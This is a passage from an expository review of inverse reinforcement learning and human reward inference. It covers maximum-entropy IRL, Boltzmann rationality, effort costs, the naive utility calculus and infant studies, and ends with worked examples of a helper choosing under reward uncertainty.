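Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached an exponential rule from a different problem. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice only has to match its demonstrator's feature totals, and many different mixtures of behaviour do so. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −(sum of p × log p), which commits the learner to nothing beyond the observed totals. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is

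P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / (sum of the same quantity over all paths).

This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, applied to whole paths instead of single actions. It is also the control-cost rule, because the divergence from an even default over N paths is log N minus the entropy. The algorithm fits the reward weights by raising the weight of each feature whose total is higher in the demonstrations than in the model's paths, and lowering the others, until the totals match. This produces a single set of weights, but a Bayesian learner can use the same path probabilities as its likelihood.

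Choosing randomly among paths can give different probabilities from choosing randomly among actions. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action-based model that Ramachandran and Amir used, the driver first picks one of two roads, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. These percentages change on the return trip from B to A.

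Ziebart and colleagues see this as a flaw of the action-based model, since routes with equal rewards should be equally likely. The models differ because the maximum-entropy model's default is even over whole routes, while the action-based model's is even over the options at each junction. Arbitrary features of the map can affect the predictions of both. In the maximum-entropy model, adding a near copy of a route makes drivers more likely to go that way, just as the second hall made the office worker more likely to go to the kitchen.

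The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues trained their model on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from the start and end points.

| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Routes at least 90% correct |
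|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the distance drivers travelled and about half of their routes. Rawat and Rust mistakenly report the first figure as a share of paths. The method predicted routes only slightly better than the action-based model, but it gave the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times the probability, on (geometric) average. Part of the difference in probability may come from a shortcut in the calculation, since Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model within a limited set of reasonably good routes.

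The 2008 method handles uncertain outcomes only approximately. Entropy over paths includes randomness from the environment, and Rawat and Rust explain that this biases the model towards taking risks. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices.

### Where the default comes from

So far the default has given every option the same probability, mostly for convenience. Economists who study rational inattention derive the default from what people believe before they choose. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay consider a person who does not know what the options are worth and can study them at a cost, choosing what to learn and how much. Under the best strategy, the person's choices are random and follow a generalised Boltzmann rule, in which the probabilities depend on the true values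 and the person's prior beliefs. The 2011 version by McKay and Matejka shows that the ordinary rule is the special case in which all options look equivalent beforehand.

For example, a commuter who knows that the express is usually faster tends to board it without checking the timetable, even on a day when the local train would arrive first. An observer who assumes that the commuter is equally likely to take either train by default would conclude that the commuter likes express trains.

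Rawat and Rust note that this model describes a single choice. People learn over a sequence of choices, so the model would also have to include their changing beliefs. Other researchers have since estimated the cost of attention from recorded choices.

Habits can also come from practice. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, a study of human navigation, uses the policy that participants learned during training as its default, although a default that makes every action equally likely is more common. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, use an agent's average behaviour across all states as the default, so adapting to the situation counts as effort. They simulated eight neurons that received a reward for firing exactly two spikes under one input and exactly six under another, and penalised each neuron for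 departing from its average firing rate. Their algorithm used only the firing to recover a reward with two levels and the conditions under which the neurons received it.

### A default that favours easy actions

A default can also represent laziness. Suppose each option x takes effort e(x), and under the default the agent picks easier options more often, with p₀(x) proportional to exp(−βλe(x)), where λ is the effort price. Multiplying by exp(βU(x)) gives

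p*(x) proportional to exp(β × (U(x) − λe(x))).

An agent that has an even default and subtracts an effort cost from the reward would make these same choices. Conversely, any default that gives every option some probability is equivalent to an even default with an effort cost of −(1/β) × log p₀(x), up to a constant.

In the earlier example, the two options are worth 1 and 0, and β = 2. If the worse option is easier and the default gives it a probability of 80%, the agent chooses the better option 65% of the time instead of 88%. A learner that uses the correct β but assumes an even default will infer a value difference of 0.31 instead of 1, because the default acts like an effort cost of 0.69 on the better option. If the default gives the easier option a probability of 90%, the agent chooses the better option only 45% of the time, and the learner infers that the agent prefers the worse one.

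More data does not remove the bias that an unmodelled preference for ease introduces into the inferred reward, but it does reduce the error caused by noise that is even across the options. If a learner knows that β is 2 and that the default is even, 100 choices give an estimate of the value difference with a standard error of about 0.15. At β = 0.5 the choices are noisier and the standard error is 0.41, but it still halves each time the number of choices quadruples.

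The habit and the effort cost produce the same choices only while β stays the same. Suppose the agent with the 90% default starts to choose much more carefully, so that β rises to 10. If the default was only a habit, the agent now takes the better option more than 99.9% of the time. If the better option really costs 1.1 units of effort, the agent takes it only 27% of the time, because the effort outweighs the benefit. A learner therefore needs to observe the demonstrator at different levels of care to tell a habit from a real cost.

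### Reward size and reliability

Even with the right default, a learner cannot separate β from the overall size of the reward, because only their product affects behaviour, as with PolicyWalk's tiny rewards. An agent with β = 2 and values of 1 and 0 behaves exactly like one with twice the penalty for control (β = 1) and values of 2 and 0.

Researchers therefore fix one of the two. Chalk and colleagues set the price of information to 1, since changing it only rescales the inferred reward. Ziebart and colleagues in effect set β to 1. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis inferred β along with the reward, but they needed their priors to determine the scale.

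Fixing β does no harm if the learner is used only to rank policies for one demonstrator in one setting, but it matters when the learner combines evidence from several sources, because using a single β assumes they are all equally reliable.

### Letting β vary

Some kinds of feedback take more effort to give than others. For example, comparing two robot movements is easier than steering the robot through a good one. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested whether a learner should use a separate β for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. To get around the scale problem, they first told the person which reward to pursue, so they could estimate β from the feedback.

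An experiment in simulated grid worlds estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then used the estimate to infer an unknown reward from five more. When the simulated people were very noisy, a learner that planned with the posterior mean reward lost much less value with the estimated β than with a default of 1, and only slightly more than with the true β.

Overestimating β gave worse results than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues offer a proof that if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. But the proof omits the normalising term. When that term is included, any reward with a larger gap between the best option and the rest fits error-free choices better than the true reward does.

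A simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that a learner that assumes too high a β can nearly rule out the true reward after one mistake, while one that assumes too low a β learns slowly. If the true reward is 1 for one option and 0 for the other, a mistake has a probability of 27% at β = 1, 0.7% at β = 5 and 0.005% at β = 10. A correct choice has a probability of at least 50%, however low the assumed β.

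Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Estimating β helped when people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense rewards, although a learner that knew the bias still did much better. It did not help when people overrated the chance of good outcomes. For some strengths of that bias, no combination of a reward function and a single β fitted the behaviour well.

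The value of β also affects which kind of feedback a learner should ask for. At high β, demonstrations were the most informative, because the person picks from a huge range of possible behaviour. At low β, comparisons were more informative, because a noisy person choosing from that whole range will mostly do something uninformative, while a comparison can offer two options that distinguish between the hypotheses.

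A study with seven users agreed with the simulations. Users gave demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls, and estimating β improved the rewards learned from those demonstrations. Estimating β made little difference for comparisons, which users answered almost perfectly. The sample is very small, and it is rarely possible to assign people a goal outside a laboratory. Robotics researchers have also inferred β from how a person pushes a robot.

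β can also differ between people. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, first released in 2024, give each demonstrator a separate β and a separate bias, which they add to a reward that all demonstrators share. Their method, IRLEED, estimates all of these together, and demonstrators with a higher β have more influence on the shared reward.

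In grid worlds with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better on average than those of maximum-entropy IRL across 121 combinations of noise and bias. The gains were largest when the demonstrators were precise but biased, the case in which a model with noise alone should do worst. In two Atari games, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of skilled human players with data from a trained program. IRLEED scored 17% higher than the same learning algorithm without the demonstrator model. The Atari result is weak evidence about human biases, however, because the human recordings also differed from the simulated game in colours and timing.

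Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that, under their model, other rewards can fit the behaviour as well as the true one. The likelihood depends only on each person's β times the sum of the shared reward and that person's bias. The learner could set the shared reward to zero and attribute all the behaviour to individual bias, so the method penalises large biases. This works if people's biases differ and cancel out, as in the grid worlds, where the biases were independent and had a mean of zero. But if every demonstrator dislikes walking, the penalty makes the learner include that dislike in the shared reward.

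In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) lets β depend on the state, since people may be reliable in familiar situations and erratic in others. The reward in each state is multiplied by that state's β, so the scale problem recurs in every state. A person who seems indifferent in one state may not care, or may be bad at acting on what they want. Lerner notes that the reward and β parameters are interchangeable when only one person is observed, and proposes observing several people who share a goal but differ in skill. So far the method has been tested only in one small grid world, where it recovered the parameters that had generated the behaviour. Lerner planned to test it on data from 88 people playing a cooking game, but did not run those experiments.

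### The economists' reading of the noise

Economists have fitted models of the same form, called dynamic discrete choice models, since the 1980s. If everyone in the same situation has the same best action, the model gives every other action zero probability, which is a problem when some people take one. John Rust's 1987 solution, which extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices, was to add a random term to the reward of each action. The person sees this term before choosing, but the researcher never sees it. It represents passing circumstances, such as a headache or a phone call.

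If these terms follow an extreme-value distribution with scale σ, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/σ). This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/σ, but here the noise comes from utility the observer can't see, not from mistakes. A literal reading of maximum-entropy IRL implies that people care about the entropy of their own policy, and Rawat and Rust find it unclear why they should.

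The two readings can fit the same choices equally well but imply different values for how well off the person is. In the example with values of 1 and 0 and β = 2, the person picks the first option 88% of the time under both. If the noise reflects the cost of choosing, the person's net value is 0.72. If it reflects hidden utility that averages zero for each option, the total is 1.06, with 0.88 from the visible values and 0.18 from picking each option when it happens to suit them.

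A helper who always picks the first option for the person would achieve a value of 1. This is a gain of 0.28 under the first reading and a loss of 0.06 under the second.

The difference matters in economics because researchers use these models to estimate how policies affect welfare. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 model of the Danish car market, which predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. They concede that people may not be perfect optimisers, and that little work has been done on inferring the rewards of people who are not.

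Hidden utility could in principle account for the office worker's sprained ankle, which the worker feels but the learner cannot see. But the standard model draws new random terms in every period, so it treats the pain in one minute as unrelated to the pain in the next, and ten idle minutes still mislead the learner. Rawat and Rust point to Bayesian methods from 2009 that can relax this assumption by simulating the hidden circumstances along with the rewards, though this takes more computation.

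## Effort as a cost subtracted from reward: models of how people judge others

A learner could account for the sprained ankle directly by giving each action a cost and assuming that the demonstrator weighs this cost against the reward. Psychologists developed models of this kind to explain how people understand each other. For example, we learn more about how much a colleague likes biscuits if she walks to the next building for one than if she eats one from the plate beside her.

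These models have the same parts as Bayesian IRL, but psychologists evaluate them by how closely the models' inferences match those of human observers, not by whether they recover the true reward. A close match shows how people interpret behaviour, though that interpretation may be wrong.

### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three goals, A, B and C. In their model of the observer, every move has a cost until the dot reaches its goal. A diagonal step costs √2 times as much as a straight one, and standing still costs as much as a straight step. The dot follows the Boltzmann rule, so it usually takes the lowest-cost route but sometimes strays. The observer knows the costs and the rule, and infers only the goal, by inverting the planning model.

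An observer who knows how much effort each route takes can infer something about an agent's goal from a detour. In some mazes, the wall between the dot and the goals had a gap that provided a short cut to B. When the dot went around the wall, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where the dot's latest step suited both goals equally well.

In the first experiment, 16 people rated the goals in 99 clips that stopped before the dot reached its goal. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule that uses only the latest step. The table gives the correlations.

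| Model | Judging as the dot moves | Judging afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Fixed goal, possibly with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The simple rule comes close because most clips suggest the same goal under either way of reasoning. In the first experiment, its largest errors were on the mazes with a gap, where the observer has to remember a detour.

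In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people best at β = 0.5, and the changing-goal model at β = 2. A lower β means less rational behaviour, and the fixed-goal model fits best with a lower value because it has to treat every change of direction as a mistake. Similarly, a learner with too narrow an idea of what demonstrators want will judge them less rational than they are.

Inverse planning in this form cannot represent how much the dot wants its goal. In the model, a dot keeps going until it reaches its goal, whatever the cost, and the cost per step is the same for every dot.

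### Inferring costs along with rewards

The naïve utility calculus removes both restrictions. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people, from an early age, expect others to maximise

utility = reward of the outcome − cost of the actions.

If no plan has positive utility, the person does nothing. Because people estimate utilities imprecisely, the model applies the Boltzmann rule to whole plans. The observer starts with a joint prior over reward and cost functions and updates it using Bayes' rule.

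The cost of effort can differ between people, since some find walking harder than others. If effort is measured in steps, the observer infers both the reward and the cost per step, λ.

The word "naïve" refers to the observer, because Jara-Ettinger and colleagues present the calculus as a theory of what people assume about each other. They acknowledge that real economic choices often violate these assumptions, much as everyday intuitions about physics are useful but wrong in detail.

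In one test with adults, an agent crosses a map with two kinds of terrain and may collect either of two packages. From this single path, the model jointly estimates which terrain is harder to cross and which package is worth more. An earlier conference paper, *The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions*, reports that such a model fits people's judgements better than simple goal inference. *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding*, published in 2020, extends the model to scenes with several objects and several episodes of action.

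The calculus predicts that some choices reveal more about a person's rewards than others. A person who accepts a high cost must expect a high reward, but almost any reward could justify a low cost. A refusal shows that the reward is small only if the cost was low, because a high cost can outweigh even a large reward.

### Two boxes

A small example makes these predictions exact. A person can take one of two boxes, a near one 2 steps away or a far one 6 steps away. Let d be the extra reward that the far box holds for this person. The learner considers three values equally likely, −2, 2 and 6, so the mean of d is 2 at the start. Each step costs the person λ units of reward. The far box takes four more steps, so its advantage in utility is d − 4λ. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives

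P(near box) = 1 / (1 + exp(d − 4λ)).

The person takes the near box. A learner that ignores effort sets λ to 0, so it assigns this choice a probability of 0.88 if d is −2, 0.12 if d is 2 and 0.002 if d is 6. Because the prior is uniform, the posterior is proportional to these probabilities. The mean of d falls to −1.5, and the learner infers that the person prefers what is in the near box.

If the learner knows that each step costs 1 unit, the three probabilities become 0.998, 0.88 and 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 2.00, gives a posterior of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06, and the mean of d is +0.24. The same choice is now slight evidence that the person prefers the far box's contents, which matters to anyone who wants to fetch a box for them.

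A learner that does not know λ can average over it. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the mean is −0.34. The probability that each step costs 1 unit (λ = 1) also rises from 50% to 67%, because people who mind walking take the near box more often.

| Learner's view of λ | d = −2 | d = 2 | d = 6 | Mean of d | Mean if the person had taken the far box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores effort) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −1.50 | 3.76 |
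| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 5.50 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.04 | −0.34 | 4.34 |

The last column shows the asymmetry that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe. A learner with λ fixed at 1 draws a weaker conclusion from the easy choice, and a stronger one from the hard choice, than a learner that ignores effort.

Averaging over λ does not resolve the ambiguity, though, because the choice depends only on d − 4λ, which can be the same for two different people. One person might prefer the far box by 2 units but mind walking (d = 2, λ = 1), while another prefers the near box by 2 units and does not mind walking (d = −2, λ = 0). For both, d − 4λ is −2, so they take the near box 88% of the time. After the first choice, the learner gives each explanation a probability of 29%, and the two would still be equally probable if the person chose between the same boxes a hundred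 times.

The learner can tell these explanations apart if the distance changes. If the far box is only one step further than the near one, the difference in utility is d − λ. For the person who minds walking, this is now 1, so they take the far box with 73% probability. For the person who prefers the near box, it is still −2, and the probability is 12%. If the person takes the far box this time, the probability of the first explanation rises to 63% and that of the second drops to 10%. The mean of d rises from −0.34 to 1.88.

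This calculation assumes that every step costs the same. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that the last steps of a long walk are more tiring than the first. If four extra steps cost more than four times as much as one, the learner needs to see choices at more distances to work out how cost grows with distance. The simplest remedy is to put both boxes at the same distance. The costs then cancel, however they grow, and the choice depends only on d.

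### Experiments with children

Several experiments on children use this remedy. In one that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children recognised that the puppet preferred crackers, although it had picked each treat once. A child who equated choice with preference should have said that it liked them equally. In terms of the boxes, d is positive because the puppet chose crackers at equal distances, and smaller than the cost of the extra distance because it chose cookies when they were closer.

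Children can also work out a cost from known rewards. In a second experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and another liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet could not climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb. The other puppet had no reason to climb, so its choice was not evidence about its ability.

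Even two-year-olds seem to take effort into account when they judge character. They watched one puppet make a toy play music on the first attempt and another succeed only after several. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children still preferred to play with the more competent puppet, but they judged the less competent one to be nicer. Helping would have been harder for the less competent puppet, so its refusal was weaker evidence that it was unwilling to help.

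These experiments test whether children get the direction of an inference right. They do not show that children assign amounts to costs and rewards, or combine them by subtraction.

### What infants expect

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, looked for the same reasoning in 80 babies. The infants watched a cartoon character respond to two others, a square and a triangle. It jumped a low barrier to reach the square but refused a medium one. It jumped a medium barrier to reach the triangle but refused a high one. If the character weighs reward against cost, then

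low cost < reward of the square < medium cost < reward of the triangle < high cost.

Since the character had approached and refused each target equally often, the barriers were the only evidence of its preference. In the test, both targets stood at the same distance on level ground, and the character went to one of them. Infants tend to look longer at unexpected events, so they should look longer when the character chose the square.

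The infants did so in all three versions of the experiment. The second version replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness, to separate effort from distance and speed. The third used gaps of different widths, so that the character no longer had to climb higher to reach the more valuable target.

| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time, less valued target | Looking time, more valued target |
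|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

The difference was statistically significant each time, though Liu and colleagues used one-sided tests for the ramps and gaps. They also compared computer models of the infants' responses. Only a model that represented both costs and rewards abstractly, rather than by a cue such as height, accounted for these results and earlier ones. The infants' idea of cost could come from a sense of exertion or of physical force, and the experiments do not distinguish the two. The experiments also did not test mental effort or risk.

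A general grasp of utility should also allow infants to predict choices they have not seen before. Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues (2020), in *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?*, tested this with groups of 24 ten-month-olds. In their first experiment, a character that had always chosen a banana over a strawberry could choose between three bananas and one, at equal distances. The infants tended to look longer when it chose three, the opposite of what the calculus predicts. Infants of that age crawl towards the larger number of crackers, so they know that more can be better, but they may not expect others to choose more. They may also have looked longer because three bananas were new to them.

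The other experiments were close to the two-box problem with d = 0. One banana lay behind a low wall and an identical one behind a high wall, so the character should have jumped the low wall. Infants looked at the high jump for 29.9 seconds and at the low jump for 27.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 14 of the 24 infants looked longer at the high jump. A repeat without sound effects also did not establish that infants expected the low jump.

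These null results are weaker evidence than the bananas experiment. With 24 infants, a two-sided test would nearly half the time miss an effect as large as the one Liu and colleagues found, and a Bayesian analysis of the first wall experiment mildly favoured the prediction. Schlingloff and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which 16-month-olds did expect a person to choose the more accessible of two identical objects. There is good evidence that ten-month-olds use effort to rank someone's goals, but not that they expect people to pick the best option in general.

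### The effort of a whole body

Effort is easy to compare in all these experiments because it varies with the number of steps or the height of a wall. The effort of ordinary actions is harder to quantify. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, calculate it from a simulated body. Their model, GenEA, plans at three levels. It chooses a sequence of actions such as picking up a block or jumping, turns each action into a slightly imprecise movement, and simulates how gravity and contact affect the objects. The cost of a plan is the total kinetic energy of its movements, and its probability is proportional to exp(−κ × cost), where κ plays the role of β.

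The simulation finds savings in effort that a count of steps would miss. In one case, removing a single block lets the blocks it supported fall into their final positions, so no one has to move them there.

Shah and colleagues compared GenEA's predictions with people's judgments in three experiments, each with 60 participants. In the first, participants either saw an action and judged which of two block structures the builder was aiming for, or saw the structure and judged which action had come first. GenEA's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.88. In the second, participants judged whether someone had rearranged blocks with one hand or two (correlation 0.93), and in the third, they rated how hard it would be to cross a row of platforms (correlation 0.91). In the first two experiments, participants tended to answer more slowly when GenEA gave the two options similar probabilities.

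To test whether the physics mattered, Shah and colleagues removed it from their model, GenEA. The reduced version matched people's judgements less well in each experiment. For example, it treated wooden and stone platforms alike, while people and the full model both rated the lighter wooden platforms as harder to cross. GenEA also outperformed OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.0, though newer systems have since overtaken ChatGPT 5.0.

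The results do not show that people estimate kinetic energy in particular. No other cost that Shah and colleagues tried fitted better, but GenEA still outperformed the other models when plan length replaced kinetic energy as the cost. Kinetic energy also leaves out some kinds of exertion, since holding a heavy box motionless takes effort but involves no kinetic energy.

GenEA provides a better measure of effort for inferring rewards, which could replace the number of steps in the two-box example, but it does not provide λ. The goal in these experiments is a particular arrangement of objects, which the builder is sure to pursue, so the model does not need to account for whether the goal was worth the effort.

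### Effort that buys a chance of success

Reaching a box takes a fixed number of steps. In many tasks, people decide how hard to try, and trying harder only makes success more likely. Verguts, Vassena and Silvetti (2015), in *Adaptive effort investment in cognitive and physical tasks*, give a simple model of this. Let e be the effort, D the difficulty of the task, r the reward for success and c the cost of a unit of effort. The chance of success is e/(D + e), so

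utility = r × e/(D + e) − c × e.

The first unit of effort raises the chance of success the most, and each further unit adds less. The person should stop when the gain from a little more effort equals its cost. Differentiating with respect to e gives this condition:

r × D/(D + e)² = c.

Solving it for e gives the best effort:

e = √(D × r/c) − D.

If r/c is no greater than D, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the best choice is not to try. The table uses r = 2 and c = 0.2, so r/c is 10.

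| Difficulty D | Best effort e | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 6.4 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0% |

Effort is highest at medium difficulty, because an easy task needs little and a very hard one is not worth the effort. A learner that takes hard work as a sign of interest would wrongly infer that this person cares most about the medium-difficulty task, when they want success equally in every row.

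A learner that knows the difficulty can run the formula backwards:

r/c = (e + D)²/D.

An effort of 1.6 at a difficulty of 6.4 gives 8²/6.4 = 10, and the same effort at a difficulty of 0.4 gives 2²/0.4 = 10. Both rows give the correct ratio of reward to cost, but effort depends only on this ratio. A person with r = 20 and c = 2 would try as hard as the person in this example at every difficulty. Changing the difficulty therefore does not separate reward from cost the way moving the far box did.

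If the person makes no effort, the learner can infer only that r/c is at most D. If the person makes an effort e but the learner does not know the difficulty D, the learner can infer only that r/c is at least 4e, the formula's lowest value for that effort, which occurs when D = e. Difficulty is often unknown because, as Verguts and colleagues note, it depends on a person's abilities and experience.

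The cost c also varies, for example with fatigue. A learner that treats it as fixed will mistake a tired person for one who has lost interest. Verguts and colleagues cite experiments in which animals gave up working for a large reward and took a smaller, easier one when dopamine was depleted in a brain circuit that regulates effort. A learner with c fixed could explain this only by inferring that the large reward no longer appealed to the animals.

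One way to find c is to add a bonus of known value. In the example, a bonus of 1 raises the ratio from 10 to 15. The increase of 5 equals 1/c, so c is 0.2 and r is 2. This works only if the bonus doesn't change the cost of effort.

### When rewards change the sense of effort

There is evidence that rewards affect how much effort an action seems to require. In *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions*, Bioud, Tasu and colleagues (2022) trained people to estimate the energy needed for treadmill routes of varying speed and slope. Participants then saw a route together with a payment of between €0.01 and €5. They chose between running it for the money and running an easy route for nothing, and estimated how much energy the offered route would take. The payment was unrelated to the route, and participants earned a bonus for accurate estimates.

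Higher payments led people to give higher estimates of the effort, in both the first experiment (22 participants) and the second (24 participants). This held whether people accepted the route or declined it. Bioud and colleagues had expected attractive payments to make people underestimate the effort.

The second experiment tested several explanations. Participants might have assumed that better-paid routes are harder, but the effect remained when a slot-machine animation picked the route and the payment separately. It was no stronger in people who believed that effort and reward go together in life. A pleasant mood could not explain it, because the prospect of avoiding a larger loss also raised the estimates. Exciting music, which might have made people confuse arousal with exertion, had no effect.

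Bioud and colleagues favour the explanation that people automatically work out how much effort a goal justifies and partly confuse this with how much it requires. In one version of their model, people calculate the best amount of effort as if success were uncertain, much as in the formula of Verguts and colleagues, even though anyone who completed the treadmill route was certain to succeed.

Observers also judge effort partly by its reward. In *Judgments of effort exerted by others are influenced by received rewards* (Rollwage, Pannach and colleagues, 2020), pairs of people took turns pushing a virtual ball up a ramp by rapidly pressing keys. They rated their own effort and their partner's, usually after seeing how much money the attempt had earned. Among the 51 people in the analysis, larger payments led to higher effort ratings at the same level of difficulty. The effect was stronger for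 the partner's effort (average slope 0.15) than for their own (0.10).

In this task, harder ramps paid more on average, so the payment was a useful clue to effort. The model that best fitted the ratings combined the payment with the visible performance, weighting each by its reliability. People know less about someone else's exertion than about their own, and they relied more on the payment when judging a partner. More politically conservative participants also relied more on the payment, which the model's reliability weights did not fully explain.

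The two studies pose different problems for the subtraction model. Rollwage and colleagues' results fit within it, because the joint prior over rewards and costs can include a belief that greater effort brings greater reward. Even without that belief, observers may have reason to infer a higher cost from a higher reward. Suppose a task costs 1, 3 or 5 units with equal probability, and a person who acts only when the reward exceeds the cost decides to do it. If the reward is 2, the cost must be 1. If the reward is 6, all three costs are possible and their mean is 3.

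The treadmill results are harder to accommodate, because they concern the person who acts. If the reward alters the cost the person expects, utility is no longer a reward minus a separate cost, and the bonus method would give wrong estimates. For example, if a bonus of 1 also raised c by a tenth, from 0.2 to 0.22, the ratio would rise to 13.6 instead of 15. The learner would estimate c at 0.275 and r at 2.75, both more than a third too high.

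The error in the two-box case would go the other way. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of extra reward makes the far box seem a quarter of a step further away, and that λ is 1. A person for whom the far box is worth 6 units more would then expect 5.5 extra steps instead of 4, and would take the near box 38% of the time instead of 12%. After the near box is taken, the mean of d would be 0.92 for a learner that modelled this bias, but only 0.24 for one that treated reward and effort as independent. The second learner would therefore underestimate how much the person wanted the far box.

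## Acting on inferred rewards when no reward is observed

So far the learner has only formed beliefs about the two boxes. Now suppose it is a helper that has to fetch one of them for the person. Walking takes the helper no effort, and it will never see how much the person enjoyed the box.

The helper can't observe rewards, so it must infer them from what the person does or says, using a model of why. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent sees the reward after every action, so it can try things out and repeat what works. In active reinforcement learning, the agent must pay to see a reward. In a clinical trial, for example, the reward is the patient's health, and measuring it may take an expensive test.

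### Learning from choices without outcomes

People can learn from another person's choices without seeing the rewards. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (2017), Collette, Pauli and colleagues scanned 43 people while they watched another player choose between slot machines. The three machines paid out the same three foods with different probabilities, which nobody knew at the start. The player saw which food came out, but the participants did not. On a third of the trials, the participants chose a machine themselves, again without seeing the result, and at the end they received food from one of those choices.

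The participants learned each player's tastes before watching them play. One player shared their tastes and the other did not. Both players were computer programs, though the participants believed they were real people. The participants chose the machine that was best for them about as often after watching either player, even though copying the second player would mostly have won them the food they liked least. But after watching the player with different tastes, they chose the worst machine more often and the middle one less often.

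A model that infers each machine's payouts and then applies the participant's own tastes fitted these choices better than an imitation model, even when Collette and colleagues let the imitation model reverse its values for a player with different tastes. Some of this advantage may come from the inference model's flexibility, though. Full Bayesian inference was too hard to compute, so the model adjusts its estimates by amounts fitted to each participant, and these amounts can also reflect the participant's tastes.

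The scans provide separate evidence. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other minds, tracked how much the chosen machine was worth to the player, whichever player it was. Participants whose activity tracked this value more strongly for the player with different tastes tended to make better choices for themselves (correlation 0.39).

### When uncertainty makes no difference

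Just as the participants had to separate a machine's payouts from the player's preferences, the helper has to separate what the person wants from the effort of walking. If the near box is worth 0 to the person, the far box is worth d. After the person takes the near box once, the helper's mean for d is −1.50 if it ignores the person's effort and 0.24 if it accounts for an effort cost of 1 unit per step.

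The first helper fetches the near box and the second fetches the far one. The second helper includes the person's effort when it interprets their choice, but not when it acts, because the helper does the walking. If the helper's own effort reduced the reward by more than 0.06 units per step, the four extra steps would outweigh the 0.24 benefit of choosing the far box.

The second helper assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06 to d = −2, 2 and 6, so it puts the chance that the person prefers the near box at 50%. Despite this uncertainty, the mean-reward theorem implies that it acts as it would if it knew that d was 0.24.

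Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, point out that the theorem applies only if the agent cannot learn anything more about its reward function. Uncertainty about rewards can therefore change what an agent does if it can still learn about them. It can also change what the agent does if the agent cares about more than the average reward.

### Guarding against the worst outcomes

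A cautious helper might care more about how badly things could go. A common measure of this is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%. For an outcome X and a level α, which is 0.9 in this example, a definition that also works for discrete probabilities is

CVaR = the highest value, over all numbers σ, of σ − (average of max(0, σ − X)) / (1 − α).

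The far box has a 50% chance of being worth −2, so its worst 10% of outcomes are all −2. The formula gives the same value at σ = −2, while σ = −1 gives −1 − 0.5/0.1 = −6. The near box is worth 0 in every case. A helper that maximises the value of its worst 10% of outcomes therefore fetches the near box, giving up 0.24 on average to avoid a possible loss of 2.

This result depends on which box we value at 0. The helper knows only the difference between the boxes, so we could equally set the far box to 0 and the near box to −d. The worst 10% of outcomes for the near box then consists of 6% at −6 and 4% at −2, which average −4.4. The far box is worth 0 for certain, so the same cautious helper now fetches it. A helper that maximises the average makes the same choice either way, because changing the zero point shifts both averages by the same amount.

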